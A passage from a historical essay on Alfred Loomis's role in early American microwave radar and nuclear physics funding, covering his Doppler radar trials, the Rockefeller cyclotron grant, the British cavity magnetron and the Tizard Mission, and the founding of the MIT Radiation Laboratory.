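where λ is the wavelength. A car moving at 30 metres a second (about 67 miles an hour) shifts the echo by 600 cycles a second, or 600 hertz. An aircraft approaching at 90 metres a second shifts it by 1,800 hertz.

These changes are tiny for a wave of three billion hertz, one part in five million for the car. The receiver can detect them without measuring the echo's frequency directly, by combining the echo with a little of the transmitted wave. The two waves drift in and out of step at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies, as two slightly mistuned piano strings do when they produce a slow throb. The difference here is 600 or 1,800 hertz, which a person can hear as a tone in headphones.

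This effect had made Hyland's meter swing in 1930. At the Navy's wavelength of about 9 metres, an aircraft flying at 90 metres a second would shift the echo's frequency by at most 20 hertz. At 10 centimetres the shift would be 90 times larger, and so easier to separate from slow changes in the equipment.

Doppler radar has an advantage over simple pulsed radar near the ground. Hills, trees and buildings send back strong echoes, but they do not move, so their echoes have the same frequency as the transmitted wave and produce no tone. The radar can therefore detect a small aircraft against a hillside whose echo is far stronger.

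The tone depends only on how quickly the distance to the target is changing. An aircraft flying at 60 degrees to the line between it and the radar produces half the shift it would if it flew along that line, and one crossing the line at a right angle briefly produces no shift. A simple set also gives the same tone whether an aircraft is approaching or flying away at a given speed.

### Trials on the golf course

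The laboratory mounted its radar in a van, which according to PBS Wisconsin was a diaper-delivery truck that Loomis's team painted in the Tuxedo Park colours as a disguise. They drove it around the golf course and tested the radar on an aeroplane piloted by Loomis's youngest son, Henry. We Are The Mighty, a website about military history and life, adds that the team pointed the radar at a nearby road and tracked cars and trucks. They later took it to the local airport and tracked small aircraft.

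Cars were sensible first targets because they were close, they passed all day at no cost, and their speeds were easy to check. Alvarez compared the set to the radars police later used to catch speeding drivers.

We Are The Mighty dates the work to the late 1930s, but the PBS film dates the truck and the flights to the summer of 1940, when Loomis brought in a team of scientists to improve the transmitter. The later date is more likely for the flights, because Loomis only took up radar in the spring of 1939 and had to wait for klystrons and build a set around them.

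Neither account gives the distance to the cars and aircraft, and Alvarez gives no distance, wavelength or power for the set. If it worked at about 10 centimetres, its klystron probably produced about one watt, judging by the tubes of the time. Without the laboratory's notebooks, the claim that the set worked can only mean that it detected nearby moving objects, and its range cannot be compared with that of the Navy's XAF.

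### Why it could not become a useful weapon

The set's main limitation was that it could not measure distance, because it sent no pulses to time. Such a radar can measure how far the echo is out of step with the transmitted wave, but at a wavelength of 10 centimetres the same reading recurs with every 5 centimetres of distance to the target. Steadily changing the transmitter's frequency gets around this, because the difference in frequency between the outgoing wave and the echo then also depends on the delay. None of the descriptions of Loomis's radar mentions such a feature.

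Both of the main jobs planned for microwave radar required knowing the distance to the target. Anti-aircraft gunners need it to work out where to aim and when the shell should explode. A night-fighter pilot has to know whether the bomber ahead is 3 kilometres away or 300 metres. A tone in the headphones would give the bomber's closing speed, and the antenna's direction would show roughly where it was, but without the distance the pilot could still overshoot or collide with it.

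A continuous wave was a reasonable choice given the klystron that Loomis could buy, because sending pulses would not have helped much with only one watt. A radar that sends a thousand pulses a second, each lasting a millionth of a second, transmits only 0.1 per cent of the time, so a tube that can never exceed one watt would average a thousandth of a watt. Such short pulses also need a receiver that accepts a wide band of frequencies, which lets in hundreds of times more noise than one detecting a tone of a few thousand hertz.

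More power was the only way to get much more range from an otherwise unchanged set. Because the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, detecting the same aircraft ten times farther away takes ten thousand times the power. A one-watt set would have needed 10 kilowatts. A larger antenna would have helped but would have defeated the purpose of using microwaves in aircraft.

A PBS Wisconsin film describes the programme as all but dead in the summer of 1940, with Loomis about to report his failure to Washington. The film may exaggerate to set up the arrival of the British magnetron, but it is right about the technical problem. That summer the government's new Microwave Committee, which Loomis chaired, surveyed American radar research and found that nobody had a strong enough source of microwaves.

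The Navy had reached a similar point after its trials on the *Leary* in 1937. Chance pointed out that Loomis championed Doppler radar when American military sets already used pulses. Loomis had a better tube than the Navy had in 1937, but his laboratory was working on a type of radar that the Navy had already stopped trying to build.

### One of two?

Alvarez wrote that the United States had two microwave radars when the British mission arrived in September 1940, Loomis's and Hansen's. Both were continuous-wave Doppler radars that used klystrons.

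According to Alvarez, Hansen built a microwave radar before Loomis's team did, which contradicts We Are The Mighty's claim that Loomis's team built the first one. A photograph on Calisphere, an online collection of Californian archives, shows the room on the Stanford campus where Hansen and the Varians developed their radar in 1939. They used one klystron as the transmitter and another in the receiver, and the first signals travelled only across the room.

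Neither was the first American microwave radar of any kind, since the Army and Navy had both tried microwave equipment years earlier. Alvarez may have left these efforts out because the services had abandoned them, or because he did not know about them. His statement is more reliable as a description of the klystron radars that existed in 1940 than as a claim about who was first. The historian David Zimmerman told PBS Wisconsin that it was extraordinary for Loomis to be working on such short wavelengths as early as 1939. Such work was unusual for a private laboratory, though the idea was not new.

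The Stanford group continued with the klystron after the British had shown the Americans a much more powerful device. In February 1941, *Secret Military Weapon*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, reported that the US Army was relying on Sperry to turn the klystron into an "invisible searchlight" for finding bombers at night. Hansen and the Varians were to work on it at the company's Long Island laboratory. The encyclopedia entry *Hansen, William Webster* confirms that they moved there in 1941 and that their projects included Doppler radar and blind landing. Alvarez recalled that Hansen spent several years looking for a wartime use for his kind of radar, without much success.

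As soon as Loomis learned of the magnetron, he stopped work on the klystron set and turned to pulsed radar. He showed the old set to the founders of the Radiation Laboratory in the winter of 1940, and it detected aircraft. Alvarez, who had arrived at MIT that November, wrote that it was the first working radar any of them had seen. The set was scrapped immediately after the demonstration.

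## How did Loomis help to finance nuclear physics before the government did?

While his laboratory was building its radar, Loomis raised money from others for nuclear physics. He helped the physicist Ernest Lawrence win more than a million dollars from the Rockefeller Foundation for a giant cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles and fires them at atoms. He also planned to raise money for Enrico Fermi's nuclear reactor, but apparently never did.

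### Loomis and Lawrence

Lawrence had invented the cyclotron at the University of California about ten years earlier and won the Nobel Prize for it in 1939. He was already good at raising money. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Rad Lab*, he solicited $550,000 in funds and equipment for the Berkeley laboratory between 1931 and 1940. The donors included the state of California, the Macy and Rockefeller foundations, and the National Cancer Institute, a federal agency. The federal government had therefore paid for a little nuclear physics before Loomis became involved, presumably for its medical uses.

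Loomis first visited the Berkeley laboratory in 1939 to help raise money for Lawrence's next machine. He also talked to the junior physicists and learned all he could about cyclotron engineering. Alvarez, then a young physicist there, thought Loomis and Lawrence suited each other perfectly. Lawrence had the ideas and the charisma, and Loomis could introduce him to rich and powerful people.

Alvarez suggested using aluminium for the magnet's coils, because the war in Europe had raised the price of copper to almost twice that of aluminium for the same volume, and aluminium has only 60 per cent more electrical resistance. A few days later Loomis showed him long calculations for several altered designs, which proved the suggestion wrong. Alvarez had not done the sums himself because physicists cared about improvements by a factor of ten, but Loomis thought it worth a day or two to find out whether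 he could save $50,000.

### Why the machine was so expensive

In a cyclotron, a magnet bends the paths of charged particles into circles, and an alternating voltage speeds the particles up twice on each lap. A particle of mass m and charge q, moving at speed v through a magnetic field B, follows a circle of radius

r = mv/(qB).

A particle moving twice as fast follows a circle twice as large, so each lap takes the same time and the voltage can alternate at a constant frequency. The particle spirals outwards until it reaches the edge of the magnet. Its final speed is proportional to the magnet's width, so its energy is proportional to the square of the width.

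Lawrence's largest cyclotron in 1939 had a magnet 60 inches across and accelerated particles to 16 million electronvolts (the energy a proton gains from 16 million volts). With the same magnetic field, a 184-inch magnet should accelerate them to about 150 million. It would need more than 4,200 tons of steel and copper, whereas his heaviest cyclotron weighed about 220 tons.

It was also uncertain whether such a machine would work. According to Berkeley Lab's *75 Years of World-Class Science*, even 100 million electronvolts seemed to defy the laws of nature. As particles approach the speed of light, they behave as if they were heavier, so their laps take longer and they fall out of step with the voltage. Lawrence proposed to use a million volts or more so that the particles would reach full energy in a few dozen laps, before they fell too far out of step.

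### The Rockefeller grant

Lawrence announced his plans in September 1939, and the Rockefeller Foundation took an interest the following month. Its limited funds delayed the project over the winter, but in early February 1940 the foundation began taking definite steps towards a grant.

According to Alvarez, Loomis was instrumental in getting almost all the leading scientists to support the proposal, so the foundation didn't have to judge between factions competing for what Alvarez called the largest sum ever given to a physics project. A photograph in the Department of Energy's *Berkeley Meeting* shows Loomis at a meeting about the cyclotron at Berkeley on 29 March 1940, with Lawrence, Vannevar Bush, James Conant, Karl Compton and Compton's brother Arthur, a Nobel laureate in physics. The foundation's trustees approved the grant on 3 April.

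It is hard to tell how much of this was Loomis's doing. Warren Weaver, who directed the foundation's work in the natural sciences, already admired Lawrence, and the Nobel Prize had strengthened Lawrence's case. The foundation had also been moving towards a grant for nearly two months when the scientists met at Berkeley. Loomis's campaign probably helped reassure the trustees, but there is no good evidence that they would have refused without it.

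The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1940* records a grant of $1,150,000 for building, housing and installing the cyclotron. Alvarez's figure of $2.5 million can't be right, because the foundation appropriated only $2,188,180 for all the natural sciences that year. He was retelling, decades later, a story he had heard from Lawrence, and he may have misremembered the sum or confused it with another.

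The Berkeley laboratory's publications give different figures for the grant. Its booklet *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron* mentions grants totalling $1,225,000, which would fit the foundation's figure of $1,150,000 if other donors gave $75,000. Two later histories, *75 Years of World-Class Science* and *Deflecting Physics for War*, put the Rockefeller grant at $1.4 million. Neither explains the extra $250,000, which may have been the university's share of the cost. The foundation's annual report is the best evidence of what it gave.

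Alvarez doesn't mention any gift to the cyclotron from Loomis himself. Loomis contributed his time, his reputation among scientists and his acquaintance with businessmen.

### Copper from the Guggenheims, steel from Stettinius

Once the foundation had approved the grant, Loomis helped Lawrence bargain for materials. Lawrence told Alvarez that the two men first met the Guggenheims, the mining family, in New York and agreed a favourable price for copper. He said Loomis then telephoned Edward Stettinius, the chairman of U.S. Steel, who soon received them in his office, where Lawrence described the great cyclotron.

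Alvarez does not say what they paid for either metal, so we cannot work out how much Loomis saved. His connections also did not guarantee delivery. Construction of the cyclotron began in August 1940 with money from private donors, but by the spring of 1941 the government was rationing strategic materials and the laboratory could not get the steel it needed to finish the machine. According to Berkeley Lab, Lawrence appealed to the OSRD, the new federal research agency, and by January 1942 the cyclotron had a high wartime priority for steel.

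### The plan to fund Fermi's reactor

When Loomis returned to Berkeley in early 1940, he told Alvarez that his next big project was to arrange funding for Fermi's plans to build a nuclear chain reactor. Fermi was working at Columbia University in New York with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist.

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, about two for each one absorbed. If at least one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction can sustain itself. Slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium, so Fermi and Szilard wanted to build a large pile of uranium and graphite, in which the graphite would slow the neutrons. They first needed several tons of graphite to find out how many neutrons it would absorb.

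The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the pile would have been too big for a bomb but might have powered ships. In 1939, Fermi thought a bomb was unlikely.

The research had begun on very little money. Szilard, in *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), recalled trying to raise funds for an experiment to test whether uranium released neutrons when it split. His wealthy friends asked how sure he was that it would work. A less wealthy inventor lent him $2,000, which he used to rent a gram of radium, and the experiment succeeded in March 1939.

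That October, after a letter from Albert Einstein, President Roosevelt's new Uranium Committee met for the first time. Szilard wrote that his group wanted official recognition from the government rather than money, because recognition would help them raise private funds. Money came up by accident, and the committee promised them $6,000 for graphite. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a possible chain reaction between June 1939 and April 1940.

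The $6,000 came from the Army and Navy in February 1940. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the atomic bomb project, reports that only about $3,200 of it had been spent on graphite and cadmium by November. The Rockefeller grant for the cyclotron, approved within two months of the $6,000, was about 190 times as large. The grant paid for a huge machine and the $6,000 for preliminary measurements, but the gap shows how little the government was spending on uranium at that point.

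On 15 June 1940 the committee's scientific advisers recommended spending about $140,000 on the reactor, with $40,000 for measurements and $100,000 for materials. This was about an eighth of the Rockefeller grant, and Loomis could easily have paid it himself. Alvarez's recollection is the only evidence for Loomis's plan to raise money. Alvarez doesn't name any donor Loomis approached, say how much Loomis hoped to raise, or explain why he didn't pay the whole sum himself.

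Szilard remembered fear of Congress as the obstacle on the government's side. He wrote that the committee's chairman dissolved the group of technical advisers, which included Fermi and himself, because Congress might investigate if the government spent something like half a million dollars and a chain reaction turned out to be impossible. It would then be awkward, he explained, to have relied on advice from men who were not American citizens or had only recently become so. As one of those excluded, Szilard may have remembered the explanation uncharitably. Atomic Archive confirms that Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the committee when he took it over that summer, but gives security as the reason.

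Alvarez wrote that the arrival of the Tizard Mission, the British delegation that brought the magnetron, cut short Loomis's involvement with reactors. Loomis was already busy by then with radar and the Microwave Committee. The reactor project also needed private money less after Bush's NDRC took over the Uranium Committee in June 1940. In November the NDRC signed a $40,000 contract with Columbia, using money from the Army and Navy.

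Federal spending on uranium then grew slowly. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects totaling about $300,000, roughly a quarter of what the Rockefeller Foundation had given for one cyclotron. Smyth noted that the NDRC had by then approved several million dollars for the Radiation Laboratory at MIT. The government could spend heavily on new military research when it expected results, but it was not yet convinced that uranium would produce any.

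### From cyclotron to uranium separation

The 184-inch magnet was first used in the atomic bomb project. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, but a bomb needs the rare isotope uranium-235, which is chemically identical and about 1.3 per cent lighter. Parkins (2005), a physicist who took part in the project, writes that in late 1941 Lawrence volunteered his existing 37-inch magnet and the unfinished 184-inch one for an attempt to separate the isotopes.

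The method uses the same equation as the cyclotron. If a voltage accelerates charged uranium atoms of both kinds to the same energy, the lighter ones move slightly faster, but their smaller mass has a larger effect, so they follow a tighter circle. The radius is proportional to the square root of the mass, so it is about 0.6 per cent smaller for uranium-235. In a circle 2 metres across, the two isotopes are about 13 millimetres apart after half a lap, and separate containers can collect them.

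Laboratories had separated minute quantities of uranium-235 this way, but collecting enough for a bomb with ordinary equipment would have taken about 25 million years. Lawrence used the laboratory's own funds to convert the 37-inch cyclotron for a first demonstration, and the OSRD contributed $400,000. In March 1942 his team produced a sample with five times the natural proportion of uranium-235.

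During 1942 the team used the 184-inch magnet to test designs for full-scale separators, called calutrons. The government then built hundreds of them, with new magnets, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb passed through those calutrons.

During the war Loomis was an informal link between Stimson, the Secretary of War, and the leaders of the bomb project, including Lawrence, Fermi and Arthur Compton. Alvarez believed that the trust between Loomis and Stimson helped the project avoid bureaucratic obstacles. He recalled that Loomis kept a hotel room in Washington partly to be able to talk to Stimson at short notice.

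### Was the cyclotron private military research?

The cyclotron eventually served the war, but its sponsors had paid for it as a research tool. In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation described it as "an adventure in pure discovery", and listed the grant under experimental biology because cyclotrons made radioactive materials for medical and biological research. The grant was not secret, and Science News' *4,900-Ton Atom Smasher Financed by Rockefeller* (1940) announced it less than three weeks after the trustees' decision.

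After Hiroshima, Raymond Fosdick, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote in its *Annual Report 1945* that the foundation had played an "unwitting part" in creating the bomb. He acknowledged that the 184-inch cyclotron had contributed materially to one phase of the project, and that 23 of the project's leaders had trained on Rockefeller-funded fellowships. But he insisted that nobody had been thinking of an atomic bomb when the foundation made the grants.

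Fosdick had an obvious reason to say this in 1945, and it is not quite true of everyone involved. Lawrence had suggested that the machine might set off chain reactions and release nuclear energy, and Loomis was planning to fund Fermi's reactor during the same months. The claim is even weaker for the $60,000 the foundation added in 1942 so that workmen could finish the cyclotron by working three shifts a day. The foundation still described the machine as a source of radioactive elements for medicine and biology, but by then Lawrence wanted its magnet for uranium. The foundation's 1940 account does support Fosdick about the original grant.

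The cyclotron is weak evidence that private donors can start military research before a legislature decides on it, because there was no military project for Congress to approve or reject when the Rockefeller trustees voted. Loomis's radar was different because he chose a military purpose at the start. Fermi's reactor would have been a closer parallel to radar than the cyclotron, since Szilard and others were already warning the government about atomic bombs, but there is no sign that Loomis ever raised money for the reactor.

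## What did the British magnetron change?

The cavity magnetron, a British vacuum tube, produced microwave pulses thousands of times more powerful than the output of the klystrons Loomis could buy. It made pulsed microwave radar practical, and Loomis gave up his Doppler set as soon as he learned of it. This decisive device in American microwave radar came from a British government programme in which Loomis had no part. Physicists at the University of Birmingham invented it in February 1940 while working for the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, and the British government disclosed it to the United States that September.

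### How it works

A magnetron is a vacuum tube in which a magnet, rather than a wire grid, controls the electrons. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) traces it to Albert Hull of General Electric, who began work on it in 1916 to get around a patent dispute over the grid. Later magnetrons could generate microwaves, but the ones available to radar researchers were weak. The RCA magnetron that the Signal Corps used in its disappointing 1934 trials produced about 2.5 watts at 9 centimetres.

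John Randall and Harry Boot, in Birmingham, combined the magnetron with the cavity resonators of the klystron. They drilled a hole through the middle of a copper block and six more around it to serve as the cavities, then cut a narrow slot from each cavity to the central hole. A hot cathode, which gives off electrons, ran down the central hole, parallel to the field of a large magnet.

A high voltage pulls the electrons outwards from the cathode towards the copper. The magnetic field bends their paths, so they drift around the cathode in loops instead of flying straight across. Their average speed around the tube is roughly

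v = E/B,

where E is the strength of the electric field and B that of the magnetic field.

As the electrons pass the slots, they set off microwaves in the cavities, much as air blown across a bottle makes it hum. The voltage across each slot reverses billions of times a second. An electron that meets an opposing voltage slows down and gives some of its energy to the microwaves. If it reaches the next slot half a cycle later, the voltage there has reversed and opposes it too, so it loses energy at slot after slot while spiralling out to the copper. An electron that meets an accelerating voltage gains energy instead, but the magnetic field soon turns it back to the cathode. (A diagram caption in Brittain's article swaps these two groups.) A small loop of wire in one cavity picks up the microwaves and feeds them to the antenna.

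When neighbouring slots alternate in this way, an electron circling past six slots completes one orbit every three cycles, or about a billion orbits a second at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. The voltage and magnetic field must suit the cavities, or the electrons fall out of step with the oscillation.

The klystron needs a thin, straight beam, and the Birmingham group had trouble packing enough electrons into one. A magnetron can draw electrons from all around its cathode and take energy from them several times. Randall and Boot's copper block was also the outer wall of the tube, which made it much easier to cool.

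### Who invented it, and who paid?

In the summer of 1939 the British government brought Mark Oliphant, professor of physics at Birmingham, into its secret radar programme. Oliphant urged the development of a tube that could produce pulses of about 1 kilowatt at a wavelength of 10 centimetres (Redhead, 2001, *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*). Soon after war began in September, the Admiralty's Committee on Valve Development, which coordinated work on vacuum tubes for all three services, gave Birmingham a contract for transmitting tubes and Oxford one for receiving tubes. A history from the University of Edinburgh (2024) also describes Oliphant's group as Admiralty-funded.

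Bournemouth University's *The Magnetron* dates the Birmingham contract to December 1939, a month after Randall and Boot worked out their design. Even if the formal contract dates from then, the work began as a government assignment. Oliphant's group had gone to a government radar station on the Isle of Wight two weeks before the war, and *GEC Wembley Laboratories and the Cavity Magnetron*, from the archives of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, dates the group's assignment to soon after war broke out.

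Oliphant had seen the klystron in America and put most of his group to work on more powerful versions. Boot, a 22-year-old graduate student, came back late from the Isle of Wight and found the klystron jobs taken. He and Randall, who also had little to do, began to study microwave detectors. They had no microwave source to test the detectors with, so they decided to build one, and settled the main features of the magnetron in one afternoon.

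They first ran the magnetron on 21 February 1940. It drew sparks from the air at its output terminal, and they soon measured 400 watts of continuous power at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres. Eric Megaw, a magnetron expert at Britain's General Electric Company (GEC), which was separate from the American General Electric, recorded only about 150 watts when he saw the tube in April. Both figures were far above the klystron's one watt.

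Others had built cavity magnetrons earlier. Redhead lists a four-cavity design that Arthur Samuel of Bell Telephone Laboratories patented in the mid-1930s, a Soviet tube of 1936–37 that gave 300 watts at 10 centimetres, and a Japanese one that gave 500 watts by 1939. Randall and Boot almost certainly did not know about any of them. Redhead credits their success to making the copper block part of the tube's outer wall and putting the output loop inside a cavity. The British also had an urgent use for the magnetron and a company ready to develop it into a tube that an aircraft could carry.

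That company was GEC. The Birmingham tube had joints closed with sealing wax and needed a vacuum pump, cooling water and a large electromagnet. Megaw's 1946 account, reprinted in Ciardiello's *The Development of the British Cavity Magnetron*, describes how he redesigned it as a sealed, air-cooled tube with a six-pound permanent magnet. On 8 May 1940 Maurice Ponte, who worked for a French radio company, brought him a magnetron with a thick cathode coated in metal oxides. It proved that such a cathode could survive in a magnetron and supply very large currents in short bursts. Megaw put an oxide-coated cathode in his second tube, which gave about 1 kilowatt in pulses when he first ran it on 29 June and about 10 kilowatts within a fortnight. To make more copies, GEC drilled the cavities using the chamber of a Colt revolver as a guide, because it happened to be the right size.

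Some of the know-how came from private companies in Britain and France, but the programme was the Admiralty's. Its valve committee gave GEC a contract in April 1940, and Megaw wrote that the work was part of a programme "undertaken for the Admiralty". None of these histories gives the value of the contracts, and GEC may have paid some of the costs itself.

### The mission to America

Britain wanted American technology and factories, and offered its military secrets in return. Baxter, the official historian of American war research, describes in *Scientists Against Time* (1946) how the physiologist Archibald Hill came to Washington in the spring of 1940 to arrange an exchange. He had no permission to disclose anything, so he went home to press for it. Resistance to the exchange weakened after France fell in June. President Roosevelt agreed to it in July, and Winston Churchill gave final approval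 on 9 August to a mission led by Henry Tizard, the Air Ministry's chief scientific adviser.

Tizard flew ahead, while most of his team sailed from Liverpool with a black metal box containing blueprints, manuals, films and the twelfth tube of Megaw's new type. Their ship reached Halifax, Nova Scotia, on 6 September. The team's radar experts were the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft and Edward Bowen, a Welsh physicist who had worked on radar for aircraft.

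Official talks began in Washington on 10 September, before the Americans were ready. The NDRC needed the consent of the services to share military secrets. The Army gave it on 12 September, and the Navy followed four days later with more restrictions. At first the British only hinted that they had a new microwave tube, while they looked at what the Americans had achieved at 10 centimetres.

The British disclosed the magnetron on 19 September at Loomis's apartment in Washington. According to Redhead, Cockcroft, Edward Bowen and a Canadian radar scientist met Loomis, Karl Compton, Admiral Harold Bowen of the US Navy, and Carroll Wilson of the NDRC. Edward Bowen recalled that the Americans were shaken to hear that the small tube could produce 10 kilowatts.

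Baxter gives a later date, writing that Cockcroft and Bowen first showed the tube to members of Loomis's Microwave Committee at Tuxedo Park on the weekend of 28–29 September. That date is right for the committee as a group, but the disclosure itself took place on 19 September, when Loomis was the only committee member in the Washington apartment. Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory* agrees on 19 September but puts the apartment in New York and calls the event a demonstration. Redhead's location is more plausible, since the mission was holding its meetings in Washington. The event was also not a demonstration, because nobody ran the tube between when it left GEC in August and its first American test in October.

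That weekend at Tuxedo Park, the British showed the magnetron again, this time with its construction drawings, to people who could put it to use. Besides Loomis and Wilson, the Americans included Edward Bowles of MIT, Hugh Willis, who directed research at Sperry, and Charles Lauritsen of the California Institute of Technology. The group agreed that if the tube worked as claimed, the Microwave Committee would immediately hire Bell Telephone Laboratories to make copies. Loomis also told his cousin Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, who wrote in his diary that the Americans now had the chance to start two years ahead of where they had been.

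A second meeting took place at Tuxedo Park in October, after the tube had passed its test. A photograph by Cockcroft on the website *The Tizard Mission*, dated 12 October, shows Loomis outside his house with Bowen, Bowles, Wilson, Ernest Lawrence and Frank Lewis. Alvarez remembered a single British visit to Tuxedo Park, during which Loomis brought Lawrence into the Microwave Committee. Redhead does not list Lawrence among those present in September, so Alvarez probably merged the two meetings.

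The participants in the October talks chose to build a radar for night fighters, a radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns and a long-range navigation system, which was Loomis's idea. On 18 October the Microwave Committee adopted this programme and recommended a new laboratory at MIT to carry it out.

### The test at Bell

On 3 October, Bowen and Cockcroft took the magnetron to Bell's offices in New York and met five of the company's vacuum-tube experts, including Samuel, who had patented his own cavity magnetron years before. On Sunday 6 October, Bowen watched Bell's engineers switch on the British tube at their laboratory in Whippany, New Jersey. A glow about an inch long appeared at its output terminal.

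Those present estimated the power in each pulse at about 15 kilowatts, but the Bell engineer F. B. Llewellyn remembered about 10. The difference is not surprising, since the higher figure was an estimate and a magnetron's output depends on its voltage and magnet. Bell's first copies produced 10 to 15 kilowatts, so that range is safer to cite than either number.

Bell engineers Fisk, Hagstrum and Hartman recalled in *The Magnetron as a Generator of Centimeter Waves* (1946) that the two transmitting tubes in the company's 43-centimetre radar together produced only 2 kilowatts per pulse, even when driven so hard that they soon wore out. The magnetron produced at least five times as much power at less than a quarter of the wavelength.

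The day after the test, Bell's director telephoned Bowen in some agitation. His staff had X-rayed the magnetron and found eight cavities, but the British drawings showed six. Bowen suggested asking Megaw, who was puzzled too until he remembered that the twelfth tube had a different design. Megaw had deliberately chosen eight cavities so that the tube would work well with the weaker field of a light permanent magnet, but GEC had sent the old drawings. Bowen later told this as a story of wartime muddle.

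Bell then made thirty copies under an NDRC contract. By 2 December it had delivered five to the new Radiation Laboratory at MIT.

### How much range did the extra power buy?

The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, so a radar's greatest range grows only with the fourth root of its power. Going from a klystron of one watt to a magnetron of 15 kilowatts multiplies the range by

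15,000^(1/4) ≈ 11,

if nothing else changes. A radar that could detect an aircraft 2 kilometres away with the klystron could detect it about 22 kilometres away with the magnetron.

This is a fair comparison between two pulsed radars, but Loomis's set transmitted all the time. The magnetron gave 15 kilowatts only during its pulses. At 1,000 one-microsecond pulses a second, its average power was

15,000 watts × 0.000001 seconds × 1,000 per second = 15 watts.

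If both receivers could add up all the energy returned to them, the magnetron's advantage would be only 15 to 1, and its range would be about twice as great (15^(1/4) ≈ 2).

A practical receiver would probably do better than that, but the magnetron's 15 kilowatts would still not have multiplied the range of Loomis's set by eleven. Suppose, for illustration, that the pulse receiver accepts a band of frequencies a million hertz wide, while the Doppler receiver accepts only tones up to 5,000 hertz. The pulse receiver then lets in 200 times as much noise. A single pulse has 15,000 times the power of the klystron's wave, so the ratio of signal to noise is 75 times as high, and the range is about three times as great.

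One watt is also low for klystrons in general. Ciardiello writes that the first magnetron was about ten times as powerful as Oliphant's klystrons, which suggests that they produced about 40 watts, still far below Oliphant's target of 1 kilowatt.

The pulses mattered as much as the extra range because they let radar measure distance, which Loomis's set could not do. A one-microsecond pulse is 300 metres long, so a simple pulsed radar can separate two aircraft in the same direction if one is more than 150 metres behind the other. It can measure the distance to a single aircraft more precisely. Baxter wrote that wartime radars could time an echo to a thirtieth of a microsecond, which corresponds to about 5 metres. A pulsed radar also receives echoes while its transmitter is off, whereas a continuous-wave set has to detect faint echoes while its transmitter is running beside the receiver.

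The klystron remained useful in receivers, which need a weak microwave signal of their own to compare with the echo. Robert Sutton, working for the Admiralty, had a small klystron running for this purpose by July 1940. Redhead credits Sutton's klystron and the magnetron with making the first microwave radars possible.

### What Loomis had to offer

Loomis had good reason to drop his Doppler set. A small group from MIT had spent the summer at Tuxedo Park working on microwaves, and Baxter wrote that they were stuck because no tube could produce strong enough pulses. The magnetron solved that problem. Its pulses could measure the distance to a bomber, which was essential for the night-fighter radar that the British wanted first. Alvarez recalled that Loomis worked on pulsed microwaves for the next five years.

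According to Alvarez, the British briefed Loomis because of his standing among scientists and because his laboratory had built a microwave radar. His position as chairman of the Microwave Committee was probably reason enough, but he could also offer the mission things that few others could. His staff had already tried their radar on aircraft, so they understood what the magnetron would make possible. His house was so secluded that British officers, professors and company men could spend a weekend there discussing a military secret without attracting attention. He also knew the companies that would have to make the equipment. His committee included men from Bell, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry, and Alvarez credits him with arranging for industry to supply the parts for the first night-fighter radars.

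Not all of this came from his private laboratory. The Microwave Committee was a government body, and its chairman could have called on the same companies without owning a house at Tuxedo Park. Bell tested and copied the magnetron using skills developed in its own research.

Canada's experience suggests that a country could use the magnetron without a laboratory like Loomis's. Its National Research Council had only five scientists in its radio section when the war began. The mission left the original tube there in the autumn of 1940, and the Northern Electric Company in Montreal delivered satisfactory copies early in February 1941, about two months after Bell's first deliveries to MIT. The Canadians did have some help, since Northern Electric had ties to Bell and Canadian scientists had attended the meetings in Washington and Tuxedo Park. Still, nobody in Canada had known anything about 10-centimetre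 magnetrons before September. Loomis's preparations may have saved the Americans some weeks or months, but the United States would very likely have received the magnetron and been able to copy it without him.

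## How did the work move from Tuxedo Park to MIT?

Between June and November 1940, Loomis went from paying for a small radar project to supervising a large one for the federal government. President Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee in June, and in July Loomis began to chair its Microwave Committee. In October, Loomis's committee chose MIT as the site for a central radar laboratory. Most of the people who made this choice had close ties to MIT, and Loomis was one of its trustees. In November he closed the Tuxedo Park laboratory so that its staff could join the new one.

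### Bush's committee

The NDRC was the idea of Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who had been vice-president of MIT before he took over the Carnegie Institution. Bush also chaired the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which Congress had set up in 1915. The committee ran its own laboratories and paid universities to study flight. After war broke out in Europe, Bush wanted a similar body for other weapons. He discussed the idea with Karl Compton of MIT, James Conant of Harvard and Frank Jewett, who was president of both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences.

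In May 1940, according to Baxter, Bush asked a colleague to draft an act of Congress that would create the committee. Without waiting for Congress to pass it, he took a one-page proposal to Roosevelt as the German army swept across France. Roosevelt approved it on 12 June after about fifteen minutes, and the formal order followed on 27 June. The money was to come from a large sum that Congress was about to put at the President's disposal.

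Bush's committee had eight members, including a general and an admiral. The five civilians besides Bush each ran a division, and Compton's covered detection, controls and instruments. When Conant was invited to join, he asked only whether the committee was real and whether Bush would head it. The Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, welcomed the plan because he expected that equipment orders would swamp the Army's laboratories. He offered to hand over some of the Army's research and the money for it.

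Compton's division first considered working on searchlights, sound detection and infrared as well as radio, but almost at once limited its detection work to microwaves. The National Defense Research Committee's official report on radar (1946) gives several reasons. The Army and Navy were already improving longer-wavelength radars and getting them into production. Microwaves seemed too speculative for the services to pursue in wartime, and they were the one area of radar in which civilian laboratories had some experience. The NDRC thus took over the neglected field that Loomis had been funding since 1939.

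### Loomis and his colleagues

Compton asked Loomis to organise the microwave section. The NDRC report attributes the choice partly to his energy and his experiments at Tuxedo Park, which Bush and Compton were following closely. It also mentions his friendship with both men, his gifts to microwave research at MIT, and his positions as a trustee of MIT and the Carnegie Institution. As head of the NDRC's radar division, Loomis approved the report for publication, so it is not an independent judgement of his merits, but it shows that his colleagues saw these connections as qualifications.

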